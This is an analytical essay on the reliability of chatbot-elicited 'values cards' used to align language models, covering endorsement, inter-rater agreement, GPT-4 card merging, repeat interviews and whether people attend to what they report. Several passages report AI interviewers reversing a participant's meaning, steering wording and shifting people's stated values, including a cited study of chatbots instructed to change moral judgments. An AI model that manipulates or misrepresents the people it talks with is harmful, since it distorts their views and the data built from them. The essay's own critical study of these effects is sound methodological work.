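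Hall and colleagues also suggest that the reversed attitudes might have lasted if nobody had explained the trick afterwards. If so, agreeing to a description may help to make it true. This complicates another encouraging result from the trial, that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. They may have come to see what they already cared about, or they may have been talked into something new. They would sincerely endorse the card in either case, so a researcher would need evidence of their values from before the interview to tell which had happened.

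### Aren't people the authority on their own values?

A defender of the method could reply that this treats participants as unreliable witnesses, when they are the authorities on their own values. If a woman says that being faithful to God matters to her for its own sake, no instrument could show that she is wrong. The definition supports this reply, since an attentional policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well. She could also keep editing the card until she was satisfied with it.

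A participant's endorsement seems to support part of what a card implies. She has special authority over what she regards as worthwhile, but much less over whether she attends to those things while choosing, and none over whether a stranger with the same card shares her value. Even about what matters to her, her agreement is good evidence only if she understood the chatbot's questions and compared the card with what she thinks.

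The published interview that produced the card Religious Adherence is a useful test of the reply because it shows the participant's objections and what happened to them. The chatbot asked whether the card reflected what she valued and what she would like ChatGPT to pay attention to. She agreed at first, then refused to encourage people in other faiths, and finally accepted the card for fellow Christians only.

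Her opening yes is decent evidence that adhering to her religion matters to her. But she objected to the card's reference to "the user's religious beliefs", whatever those might be. In effect, she asked to replace "religious" with "Christian". The chatbot explained why the card didn't need that edit, then changed the question until she could give a partial yes. So being free to edit the card helped her very little in this interview.

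She didn't object to the feelings of loyalty and blessing that the software had added, or to its omission of other people's feelings. One interview can't establish a pattern, but people plausibly notice the parts of a card that offend them and overlook omissions and inoffensive additions.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that the winning value in the same part of the moral graph was Faith-anchored Personal Growth, which would have ChatGPT consider a person's relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. They cite the 89% as evidence that most people who began with an ideological reply were impressed by both the winning value and their own card. They don't report what this participant thought of the winning value, but given what she had said about Muslims and Buddhists, it's hard to imagine her ranking it above her own.

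The reply about editing would be stronger if it included counts. If many participants asked for substantial changes and got them, that would be good evidence that they checked the cards carefully. If almost everyone accepted the first draft, the drafts may have been excellent, or people may have wanted to move on. Klingefjord and colleagues report neither count, though anyone with the full set of transcripts could produce both.

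### Can people pick out their own card?

The most direct way to estimate $b$ is to give some participants a card from a stranger's interview and ask how well it expresses what they care about. A researcher could also show each participant her own card among several others and ask her to find it. Either test would take a few minutes at the end of an interview.

Psychologists who study expert judgment have run recognition tests of this sort, and their results are the closest available precedent. In their method, called judgment analysis, a person judges many hypothetical cases that differ in several pieces of information, or cues, and a statistical model estimates how much weight each cue had in the judgments. This set of weights is the person's *policy*. When researchers ask people to state their own weights, the answers usually match the estimated weights only moderately. That could mean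 that people don't know their own policies, or that they know them but can't express them as numbers, which a recognition test doesn't require them to do.

In an experiment published in 1989, Reilly and Doherty asked 40 students to assess jobs. In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), they asked four groups of about 20 students to judge potential room-mates. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, reviews both experiments and reports that students picked out their own policies from everyone else's far more often than they would have by chance. In the 1992 experiment, students did best in the group whose members agreed least in their judgments. In three of the four groups, students were also better at picking out the weights they had stated than the weights estimated from their judgments. They may have remembered the numbers they had given, or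 they may have really believed that the stated weights were theirs.

Harries points out that to recognize your own policy, you need to know both what it is and how it differs from other people's. If everyone judges room-mates in much the same way, even a student with perfect insight will struggle to pick out their own policy.

Harries ran a similar test with 32 British general practitioners. On average ten months earlier, they had judged whether to prescribe certain drugs to a series of hypothetical patients. Each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of policies, one their own and 11 from colleagues, and chose three that might be theirs. A doctor guessing at random would include their own chart 25% of the time.

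For drugs that lower blood lipids such as cholesterol, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) included the policy estimated from their decisions, and 18 of 30 (60%) included the policy they had stated. For migraine prevention, where doctors agreed with one another more, the figure was 12 of 30 (40%) for both kinds of policy. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the journal report of this experiment, emphasises that the doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those the researchers had derived statistically.

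Some of these hits were lucky guesses. If every doctor either recognised the chart or guessed at random, a little under half recognised their policies for lipid drugs and about a fifth recognised theirs for migraine.

This evidence is indirect but mildly encouraging for values cards. People can sometimes recognise a description of how they choose, even when it is a bar chart and they see it most of a year later. Recognising a card should be easier, because it is written in ordinary language and participants see it within minutes. But between 40% and 60% of the doctors, depending on the task, preferred three colleagues' charts to their own, which is less encouraging. If such a doctor had been shown one of those charts and asked whether it looked right, they might well have said yes.

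In a recognition test for values cards, participants should pick out their card before the chatbot shows it to them, or they will remember it. The researchers should use the draft that the software wrote from the participant's own interview, not the merged card that may have replaced it. The other cards should come from the same scenario, so that a parent who has just discussed homework can't rule out cards about abortion. The researchers should also reword all the cards in a uniform style. Otherwise a woman who mentioned the Bible could find her card by looking for that word, which would show only that the software had kept it.

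With six cards to choose from, participants who guessed would be right about 17% of the time. Among 100 participants, guessing would rarely produce more than 24 correct choices, so a fairly small experiment could detect moderate recognition. Before choosing a card, participants could also rate how well each one expresses what they care about. We could take endorsement quite seriously if they endorsed 90% of their own cards and 40% of strangers', but it would mean very little if the rates were 90% and 85%. The rate for strangers' cards would somewhat overstate $b$, because some strangers share a participant's values. The researchers could reduce that problem by including cards that the software rated as very unlike the participant's own.

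## Do different readers find the same value in the same words?

In the trial, GPT-4 alone drew a value from each interview transcript and decided whether the resulting card expressed the same value as a card already in the collection. A second reader could disagree with either judgment. For example, two people might agree that a teacher looks for precise phrasings but disagree about whether her card expresses the same value as a colleague's card about avoiding misunderstandings.

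The published interview that produced the card Religious Adherence leaves a lot of room for different readings, and the chatbot itself offered several. It first told the participant that she seemed to see life as sacred and to follow religious teaching. When she said she had matured in her faith, it suggested that she valued "the process of maturation and reflection". Then it said that she considered other people's feelings and the full outcomes of her actions. It settled on consulting religious texts only after she mentioned the Bible, and the final card is mostly about consulting them.

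A second reader might have written a card about stopping when frightened to think about other people and what will happen to them. A third might have written one about noticing how one's convictions have changed. Both could point to supporting lines in the transcript, and a model would give a frightened girl different advice depending on which card it followed.

It's hard to measure how often readers find the same value in a transcript, because they write their cards in their own words. If one reader lists "passages that speak to my situation" and another lists "moments when scripture gives direction", somebody has to decide whether those are the same value. So researchers need a trustworthy way to match cards before they can measure agreement, unless they have readers choose from a fixed set.

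### Agreement beyond chance

Readers will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one value is very common. Researchers therefore usually report *inter-rater agreement*, the degree to which independent readers assign the same value to the same material, with a correction for chance. For two readers who choose from a fixed set of categories, the standard measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

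Here $p_o$ is the share of transcripts to which both readers assign the same card. $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of transcripts to which the first and second readers assign card $k$, so $p_e$ is how often they would match if they used the cards at their usual rates but ignored the transcripts. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance.

The trial gives us a rough idea of $p_e$. In the 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues found 20 values, the commonest of them in 22% of conversations. They don't give the frequencies of the other 19. If we assume that these were equally common, each appeared in about 4.1% of conversations, and two people picked at random would have the same value about 8% of the time:

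$$p_e = 0.22^2 + 19 \times 0.041^2 \approx 0.08$$

Now suppose that two readers went through these transcripts and chose the same card 60% of the time. This figure is hypothetical, since nobody has reported such an exercise. Kappa would be

$$\kappa = \frac{0.60 - 0.08}{1 - 0.08} \approx 0.57$$

The assumption about the other 19 values has little effect on kappa. Even the most lopsided distribution that fits the published figures would raise chance agreement only to about 15%, and kappa would still be about 0.53. Chance agreement is low because readers have 20 categories to choose from.

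Chance agreement matters much more when readers judge whether two cards match, because most pairs don't. Suppose two readers look at 1,000 pairs and each says "same value" for 50 of them, but only 20 of those pairs are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 920 that both reject, which is 94% raw agreement. But two readers who each said "same" at random 5% of the time would agree on 90.5% of pairs, so kappa is only about 0.37. Reporting only the 94% could obscure the fact that the readers disagreed about 60 of the 80 pairs that at least one of them wanted to merge.

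Kappa in this form treats every disagreement as equally bad. That seems too harsh for cards, since confusing Epistemic Humility with Honest Exchange is a smaller mistake than confusing it with Religious Adherence. Krippendorff's alpha allows for partial disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between the cards that readers assigned to the same transcript, and $D_e$ is the average distance we would expect by chance. Alpha also works with more than two readers and with missing readings.

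Suppose the two readers choose the same card 60% of the time, neighbouring cards 25% of the time and unrelated cards 15% of the time. If we count neighbours as 0.3 apart and unrelated cards as 1 apart, $D_o$ is 0.225. If random pairs were identical 8% of the time and neighbours 20% of the time, $D_e$ would be 0.78, and alpha would be about 0.71. Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between about 0.67 and 0.8. This example falls in the tentative range only because we set neighbouring cards 0.3 apart. If we set them 0.6 apart, alpha would be about 0.64, which is below that range.

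### How the software merged cards

In the trial, the collection of canonical cards started out empty. When a participant finished her interview, the software wrote a card but didn't show it to her yet. It first converted the card's list of attentional policies, without the title or summary, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another. It then searched for canonical cards nearby and used a prompted language model to judge whether any of them expressed the same value. The prompt applied four criteria, all of which had to hold:

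1. Someone told to pay attention to the policies on one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
2. A person who had articulated one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
3. The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
4. The people behind both cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to update both cards to remove it.

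If the model found a match, the participant saw the canonical card instead of her own draft, and the chatbot asked how well the card represented what she cared about. Otherwise, her own card joined the collection.

These criteria are stricter than asking whether two cards are similar, and they fit the definition of a value well. But three of them are predictions about people, and the model had only the text of the cards. The fourth criterion describes two people comparing their lists and agreeing on corrections. That negotiation never took place, and in the published procedure nobody asks the person who wrote the canonical card what she thinks of the later draft.

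Klingefjord and colleagues report no check of the merges by independent human readers. Although 95% of participants approved of the merged cards substituted for their own, this doesn't show whether a second reader would have made the same match.

The model may have applied the criteria loosely. Each draft was a short list of specific phrases, and the first criterion allows a merge only if two lists direct attention to exactly the same things. It would be surprising if all of the roughly 400 merged drafts met that standard. Perhaps Americans who discuss the same three scenarios really do attend to only a few things. The drafts could also match even if the people didn't, because GPT-4 may tend to reuse certain phrases.

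The result could also depend on the order in which people finish their interviews. For example, suppose Ann's draft about honesty covers doubts in the evidence, Carl's covers phrasings that could mislead, and Beth's covers both. If Beth finishes first, the model might match both other drafts to hers, so that all three people share one value. If Ann finishes first, Beth's draft might merge with Ann's while Carl's is too different and becomes a second value. The researchers could test this by rerunning the software on the saved drafts in several random orders.

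When the software misses a match, one value appears twice and its support looks smaller than it is. A false match removes a distinction that a participant made, and nobody can recover it from the final moral graph. The embedding search adds some missed matches, because the model compares only cards that the search brings together.

Human readers could check the merges with fairly little work. Two readers could apply the four criteria to a few hundred pairs of drafts, half that the software merged and half that it considered but kept apart, without knowing which were which. If the readers had a kappa of 0.7 with each other but only 0.3 with the software, the software would need fixing. If they reached only 0.3 with each other, the criteria would be too vague to apply consistently.

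### Reading values in policy opinions

The nearest direct comparison comes from *Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for finding the values that matter in a particular context. People read short opinions and inferred the values behind them. The opinions came from two Dutch public consultations in 2020, in which citizens chose between policies and could explain their choices. One set contained 59,461 opinions about lifting Covid-19 restrictions and the other 3,221 about a municipality's energy policy. A value in Axies has a name, some keywords and a defining goal, not a list of things somebody attends to, so the evidence for cards is indirect.

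Six annotators, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers who worked on values, formed two groups of three. Each annotator first read opinions alone for a little over an hour and built a list of values. The software chose opinions unlike those the group had already seen. Each group then spent nearly two hours merging its members' lists, pair by pair, and could look back at the opinions that had suggested a value. This is the task GPT-4 performed with cards, except that the person who wrote each description was in the room to explain it.

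The groups ended up with 11 and 9 values for Covid-19, and 14 and 13 for energy. Some values correspond closely, such as Economic Prosperity in one list and Economic Security in the other. But one group's Covid-19 list includes Nuclear Family and Feasibility, and the other's includes Conformity and Acceptance of Misbehavior.

To compare the lists, Liscio and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 100 opinions from each context with the values on one list. Three workers labelled each opinion, and a label counted if at least two of them chose it. Two values from different lists were associated if workers had attached them to some of the same opinions. Every value was associated with at least one value on the other group's list, and the researchers concluded that the method gives consistent results.

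This is a weak test. If workers had attached every value to ten opinions at random, any two values would have shared at least one opinion about two-thirds of the time, and a value would almost certainly have shared an opinion with at least one of the nine values on a list. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't analyse this question statistically. The lists do look related, but we can't say how much more related they are than they would be by chance.

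Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues extended the experiment in *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, where they compared these lists with Schwartz's list of ten general values, such as Security and Benevolence. This time they measured agreement between workers with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers. The analysis included 72 workers and excluded 43 others who failed attention checks.

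Workers agreed with each other significantly more often when they used the context-specific values than when they used Schwartz's, in both the Covid-19 context (p = 0.02) and the energy context (p = 0.03). With Schwartz's list, average agreement was poor, and only two values reached what the researchers call fair agreement, which by the usual convention is a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Many of the context-specific values reached fair agreement, and a few reached substantial agreement (roughly 0.6 to 0.8). Workers also found more context-specific values than Schwartz values per opinion.

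This result supports the idea behind cards because it suggests that people can recognise a value more consistently when its description fits the situation, even though workers in the same experiment rated Schwartz's values at least as clear. For example, it's easier to agree that someone who complains about lonely nursing-home residents cares about mental health than to agree on whether she is expressing Benevolence or Universalism.

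Agreement was low for every list. Liscio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task, especially for untrained workers, and note that some values came up too rarely for kappa to mean much. The workers chose from a list of 9 to 14 values. People who write cards from interview transcripts have no list, so they have many more ways to disagree. But an interview gives them much more information than a sentence or two about nursing homes.

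Discussion can improve agreement, but the improvement may not last when the material changes. In the 2021 experiment, two policy experts rated how useful it would be for a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Their agreement, measured by a correlation for ratings on a scale, rose from 0.77 to 0.91 after they discussed their differences. The same two experts repeated the task in the extended experiment, which added Schwartz's values. This time their agreement started at 0.68 and rose to 0.74 after discussion. They may have found Schwartz's general values harder to rate, or they may have resolved particular cases in the first discussion without agreeing on a shared standard.

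### When should we expect readers to disagree?

Some researchers argue that disagreement between readers, so far counted as error, can also be information about the readers. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts on X and found that people often see different values in the same post.

The 1,079 American participants each rated 30 posts, and the median post had six raters. They rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values from a later version of Schwartz's theory, on a scale from 0 to 6. First, they practised on four invented posts and had to correct any wrong answers before they could go on. Then they rated four test posts, and the researchers turned away anyone who got fewer than two right.

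Agreement was still low. The researchers ranked the 19 values by how strongly each person saw them in a post, then correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.20 between two people, and 0.26 between one person and the average of everyone else who rated the post.

These numbers aren't comparable with kappa, and they probably understate how much people agreed. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are zero. If one person sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that 17 values are absent, but their correlation is slightly negative. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers have to leave the post out. Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative and use it mainly to compare one kind of rater with another.

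In the same study, a person's rating differed from the average of the other raters by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 6. The difference was about 1.6 points for humility and caring but only 0.4 for personal security, perhaps because few posts related to personal security and most people rated it zero.

One post in the experiment pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, and none saw tradition in it. They were split on humility, with some taking the post as a reminder to be humble about what we assume of other people. It's hard to say that either group misread it.

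Epstein and colleagues therefore take a *perspectivist* view, in which variation between annotators can be meaningful and not just noise. Part of their evidence is that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a person held the value predicted whether they would see it in a post, so people may project their own values onto what they read.

The other evidence comes from predicting individual ratings. The researchers trained a language model on posts where raters largely agreed, and its ratings of new posts correlated with individual people's at 0.29. When they adjusted its predictions using each person's answers to 25 extra questions about other posts, the correlation rose to 0.33. If people had disagreed only because they were careless, those answers wouldn't have helped predict their ratings of other posts. The improvement shows that some of the disagreement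 is systematic, but it is small, and part of it might reflect habits such as giving high ratings to everything. Most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

This defence of disagreement works better for social media posts than for cards. A post can reasonably mean different things to different readers, but a card is supposed to describe what one person attends to. If readers project their own values onto her interview, the card will partly describe their values instead of hers.

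## Would a second interview produce the same value?

If a woman had talked to the chatbot a month later, she might have told a different story and received a different card. Interviewing the same person again about the same kind of choice (re-elicitation) is the direct way to find out how often that would happen.

Klingefjord and colleagues didn't test whether a second interview would produce the same value in the 2023 trial, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. The available evidence is all indirect and comes from repeated moral choices, value questionnaires and other uses of chatbots as interviewers.

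### Why might the second card differ?

Suppose a father talks to the chatbot about his son's homework and gets a card about looking for signs of what makes the boy curious. A month later he repeats the interview and gets a card about looking for routines the boy can keep.

The cards may differ because of measurement error. He may have been tired, or the chatbot may have asked a different follow-up question or written a careless draft. In that case, we learn nothing about him from the difference.

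He may also have really changed. Perhaps a bad school report persuaded him that he had been leaving too much to his son's interests. In that case, the first card was right when the software wrote it but is now out of date.

Or in the first interview he may have been thinking of a Saturday when his son took a computer apart, and in the second of a school night at half past nine. He may always have attended to curiosity on Saturdays and to routines on school nights. Both cards would then be right, but each would apply to fewer choices than "homework" suggests.

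Finally, the first interview may have changed him. Perhaps nobody had asked him before what he looks for when his son won't work, and after saying "curiosity" aloud, he began to notice how seldom he wanted it from those evenings.

This last explanation fits the method. Meaning Alignment Institute reports that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and that people endorsed their cards even more strongly than their own earlier answers as expressions of what they cared about. After reading other people's cards and stories, 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about the values of others. If the process works as its designers hope, some participants should give a different answer in a second interview.

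Klingefjord and colleagues would count some of these differences as gains, since they hold that people's values "change productively over time". Low agreement between first and second cards therefore wouldn't alone refute the method. But this defence could excuse any result unless it comes with a prediction. If the second interview clarified the father's value, he should regard the later card as wiser. A researcher could show him both cards, undated, some weeks later and ask which is wiser. People should mostly pick the later card if clarification explains the difference, and split about evenly if the difference is noise.

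High agreement would be ambiguous too. The software writes the card at the end of the conversation, so if the conversation changed what the father values, his first card records the changed value. The second card will match the first if the change lasts. It will also match if the change fades within an hour but every interview influences him in the same way, so repeating the interview can't reveal this bias.

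The trial's software could also create agreement between the two interviews. If the father's first draft had joined the collection of canonical cards, the search would probably find it during his second interview, and a loose match would be enough for the software to give him the same card again. A study that repeats the interview should therefore compare the original drafts from both interviews.

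### How much do moral answers vary anyway?

People sometimes change their answers even when no interviewer is involved. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). The patients differed in up to eight features, such as their number of dependent children and their years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

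The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of her answers have a 32% chance of differing.

Ordinary survey answers also vary. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later.

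These people chose between fixed answers. A card depends on which story a person tells and how a model phrases it, so we should expect cards to vary more than their answers did, unless people remember their first card. Researchers can disguise a repeated kidney comparison. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes an earlier use of this kind of test, in which the researchers swapped the patients from left to right and reordered their features. But researchers can't disguise a second interview about homework, so a father who remembers his card about curiosity may repeat it to seem consistent.

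Keswani and colleagues found that people changed in different ways. Some seemed to consider fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed without a clear pattern, as they might if their attention wandered. The researchers point out that choices alone reveal little about how and why people change. Interviews can help because a participant who gives a different answer the second time can explain what happened in between. Her explanation might be wrong, but it could help show whether she had a new experience or was thinking of a different example.

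The psychologist Robert Emmons used a format much closer to a card. In *Personal Strivings* (1986), he had people repeatedly complete the phrase "I typically try to" in their own words, then rate each striving, for example on how much it mattered to them.

Strivings can be stable in two senses. If a woman rates her old list of strivings much as before, her feelings about those aims are steady. She may also write down the same aims when she starts from a blank page, which means she still describes herself in the same way. Only the blank-page test corresponds to eliciting her values again in a second interview. Asking her a month later whether she still endorses the card from her first interview would be a much easier test for the method to pass, and it would have the same problems as asking for her endorsement on the day.

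Strivings are probably steadier than cards, because people write them about their lives in general and no software rewrites them, so they would make a demanding benchmark. Participants in a re-elicitation study could list their strivings on both occasions, and the same readers could judge which strivings and which cards recurred, correcting for chance matches. If 70% of strivings recurred but only 30% of cards did, a general inability to describe oneself couldn't explain the result. The narrow context or the interview would be more likely causes.

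### Can talking about a value change it?

*Values as Truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) proposed that many values are beliefs that nearly everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. People hold them sincerely but have few arguments ready to support them. If so, examining the reasons for a value should make people less sure of their original rating. Maio and Olson found that participants who analysed their reasons changed their ratings of how important their values were, and that giving people supporting reasons protected against this.

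Their participants rated named values, so this is indirect evidence about cards. But the chatbot also asks for reasons when it asks what good a rule serves. If cards behave like these ratings, the first interview should change people more than later ones, because by the later ones they will already have thought of some reasons. Second and third cards should then match more often than first and second cards. Practice could produce the same pattern, since people also learn what kind of answer the chatbot is designed to elicit.

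Practice may also explain part of a result in *The Effect of Value-Focused Discussions on Scientists' Ethical Decision Making* (2024). Scientists invoked 308 values in interviews before value-focused discussions and 443 afterwards, and most of the increase was in ethical values. The discussions may have made the scientists care more about ethics, or the scientists may have learned that ethics was a good thing to mention.

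In the most relevant experiment, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested whether a conversation with a language model can shift people's values when the model isn't trying to (*Deflecting the Value Compass*, September 2026). They recruited 200 American adults and preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance.

The experiment had three phases. In each, participants read a real request for advice, wrote their own advice, and answered a different third of a Schwartz questionnaire. In every request, personal interests conflicted with obligations to other people. For example, one person had to decide whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who liked their current city.

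Nobody used AI in the first or third phase. In the second, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for at least five messages or until ten minutes had passed. The models' instructions, which didn't name any values, were to help people reason without recommending anything. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the request.

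Rahman and colleagues compared how much weight people gave to personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) and to social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). The table shows how much further people had moved towards personal values since the first phase if they had talked with a model than if they had read the fixed text.

| Model | Shift right after the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 6 | In standard deviations |
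|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. The effect was short-lived. By the end of the third phase, which took about six minutes, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the control group's scores, and the rest from a fall in the scores of people who had talked with a model.

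The cause of the shift is less clear. People who talked with a model spent almost four minutes longer on the second phase, so they may have shifted because they thought for longer. The models also offered considerations about a stranger's problem, whereas the values-card chatbot mostly asks people about themselves. We also can't tell from a shift in the average how many people would have received a different card.

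The timing is still a concern for anyone who uses cards, because the software writes a card at the point where Rahman and colleagues found the largest shift. They warn that a profile collected immediately after an exchange may partly reflect the priorities the exchange made salient, and they suggest measuring people beforehand or again after a delay. Repeating the interview alone wouldn't be enough, since it could produce the same shift again.

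Some effects of conversation last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people judged immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly, before and after discussing them with a chatbot. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the results, five-minute chats changed people's judgments for two weeks when the chatbot was told to shift them, while neutral chats had no effect.

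The values-card chatbot has no instructions to persuade anyone, so the neutral chats seem the closer comparison. But it tells people what they seem to value, and it can get this wrong.

### What does the interviewer contribute?

In the published interview about abortion, nearly every chatbot message summarizes what the participant has said or seems to value. One of these summaries reverses her meaning. She said with regret, of her pregnancy scare, that she "did not fully consider the full outcome" of her actions. The chatbot replied that she seemed to "reflect on the full outcomes" when making decisions.

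The chatbot then asked whether the things it had listed opened up new possibilities. She said they would "if I remember to look to the bible". Whether she remembers matters a lot if values are defined by attention, but the chatbot asked only how consulting the Bible made her feel. If it had asked how often she remembers, or had summarised her fear instead, the conversation could have ended with a different card.

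Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies a language model's summaries to see how they affect what people say next. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly evaluated the output of automated interviews, for example by how informative the answers are. An interviewer could do well on that measure while steering everyone towards the same value.

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues offers some evidence that people adopt a model's language. They compared each person's advice with the messages a model had sent that person, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same request. The share of words in the advice that also appeared in the messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the person's own conversation. This doesn't show that people adopted the model's values, and the overlap didn't explain whose values shifted.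 But borrowed wording is a bigger problem in a card interview, because the participant's wording is the evidence for what she attends to.

A model's habits of phrasing could also make repeated cards look too similar. For a given request, each model's replies to different people had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for participants' own messages. If cards share some of this uniformity, the cards from two interviews may match because the same model wrote both.

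Different interviewers also gather different material. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to text interviews with either a trained but non-expert person or an AI system. Both kinds of interview took about the same time, but the AI system asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text from the students. Only students interviewed by the AI system skipped questions. The extra text gives a card-writer more to work with, but each extra question can also influence what the participant says.

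AI interviewers also differ from one another. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared several and found that some, especially InterviewGPT, tended to repeat similar questions when they didn't get sufficient answers. A participant who keeps getting similar questions may search her memory harder, or she may say whatever seems likely to end the questioning.

Participants probably can't tell us whether an interviewer has influenced them. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale on average. But participants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues also rated the models favourably, and their ratings didn't reliably predict whose values had shifted.

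Variation between reruns on a fixed transcript is the easiest part of the interviewer's contribution to measure. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), three models each analysed the same interview about ketamine art therapy six times, and each model's runs agreed with a kappa above 0.80. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single transcript, and a model's runs can agree because they repeat the same mistake.

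Reruns were less consistent in *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), which compared models' labels with human ones. Over ten runs of one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human labels (kappa) ranged from 0.363 to 0.468. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-Chat varied about half as much. The same test on values cards would need only the saved transcripts from 2023 and the prompt that drafts the cards.

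Rerunning the draft would still understate the variation between interviews, because the conversation stays the same. A small difference in the chatbot's second question can lead the participant to tell a different story, which can then produce different criteria. A researcher who interviewed the 2023 participants again today would also probably use a newer model than GPT-4, so it would be hard to tell whether differences in the cards came from the new model or from what has happened to those people since.

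### How could an experiment separate the causes?

A better study would recruit new parents and give them all the homework scenario, so that nobody switches topic between interviews. On each occasion, before any interview, the parents would rate how well a dozen existing cards describe what they attend to when homework becomes a problem. These ratings would track changes in people who haven't yet talked to the chatbot. Researchers would then randomly assign the parents to groups.

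| Group | First occasion | Second occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Ratings, then an interview | After two weeks: ratings, then an interview by the same model |
| Different model | Ratings, then an interview | After two weeks: ratings, then an interview by another model |
| Long gap | Ratings, then an interview | After three months: ratings, then an interview by the same model |
| Not interviewed first | Ratings only | After two weeks for half and three months for the rest: ratings, then a first interview |

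Half of the returning parents begin the second interview with a reminder of the episode they discussed last time, such as the Saturday with the computer. The reminder leaves out the value and the wording of the card. The other half get no reminder. Readers who don't know which group a parent was in then judge whether the two drafts express the same value. The researchers also rerun the drafting prompt on every transcript.

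Each cause predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Cards differ about as often after two weeks as after three months. Reminders make little difference, and parents show no preference for the later card. Reruns on one transcript show how much of the error comes from drafting. |
| Real change in the person | Cards differ more often after three months than after two weeks. Ratings also drift further over three months, including among parents who haven't been interviewed. |
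| A different context | Cards match more often when the second interview begins with the same episode. |
| Change caused by the first interview | Between the two occasions, ratings change more among parents who had an interview than among those who didn't. If the change is a clarification, parents judge the later card wiser. |

Comparing the same-model and different-model groups would show how much of the agreement depends on which model conducts the interview. If 60% of cards matched with the same model and only 45% with a different one, changing the model would have removed a quarter of the matches. The study would need about 170 parents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

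All these comparisons would miss an influence from the chatbot that fades within minutes, because it would be gone by the second occasion and would return in the second interview. To detect it, some parents should repeat the ratings immediately after their first interview, and some of those not interviewed should repeat them after writing about homework on their own for the same amount of time. If only the interviewed parents' ratings changed and then returned to their earlier level, the chatbot would have caused the change.

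The researchers would need to recruit more people than they hoped to analyse. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 participants passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more of the five sessions. A study with two occasions should lose fewer, though a three-month gap would make it harder to bring people back. If parents who found the first interview unhelpful were more likely to drop out, the remaining cards would overstate how stable the cards are across the whole group.

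## Do people attend to what they say they attend to?

Suppose that, according to her card, a teacher looks out for phrasings that could mislead her listener. The most direct check would be to observe her while she chooses her words and compare what she attends to with the card. Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' 2023 trial talked about past choices, but nobody observed them making one. Cards have probably not been tested this way since, and those from 2023 would be awkward to use because they describe what ChatGPT should attend to.

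The closest evidence comes from psychologists, who have argued for half a century about whether people can report how they choose.

### The case against self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) makes the best-known case that people can't accurately report what influences their choices. In one experiment, they posed as consumer researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had made any difference.

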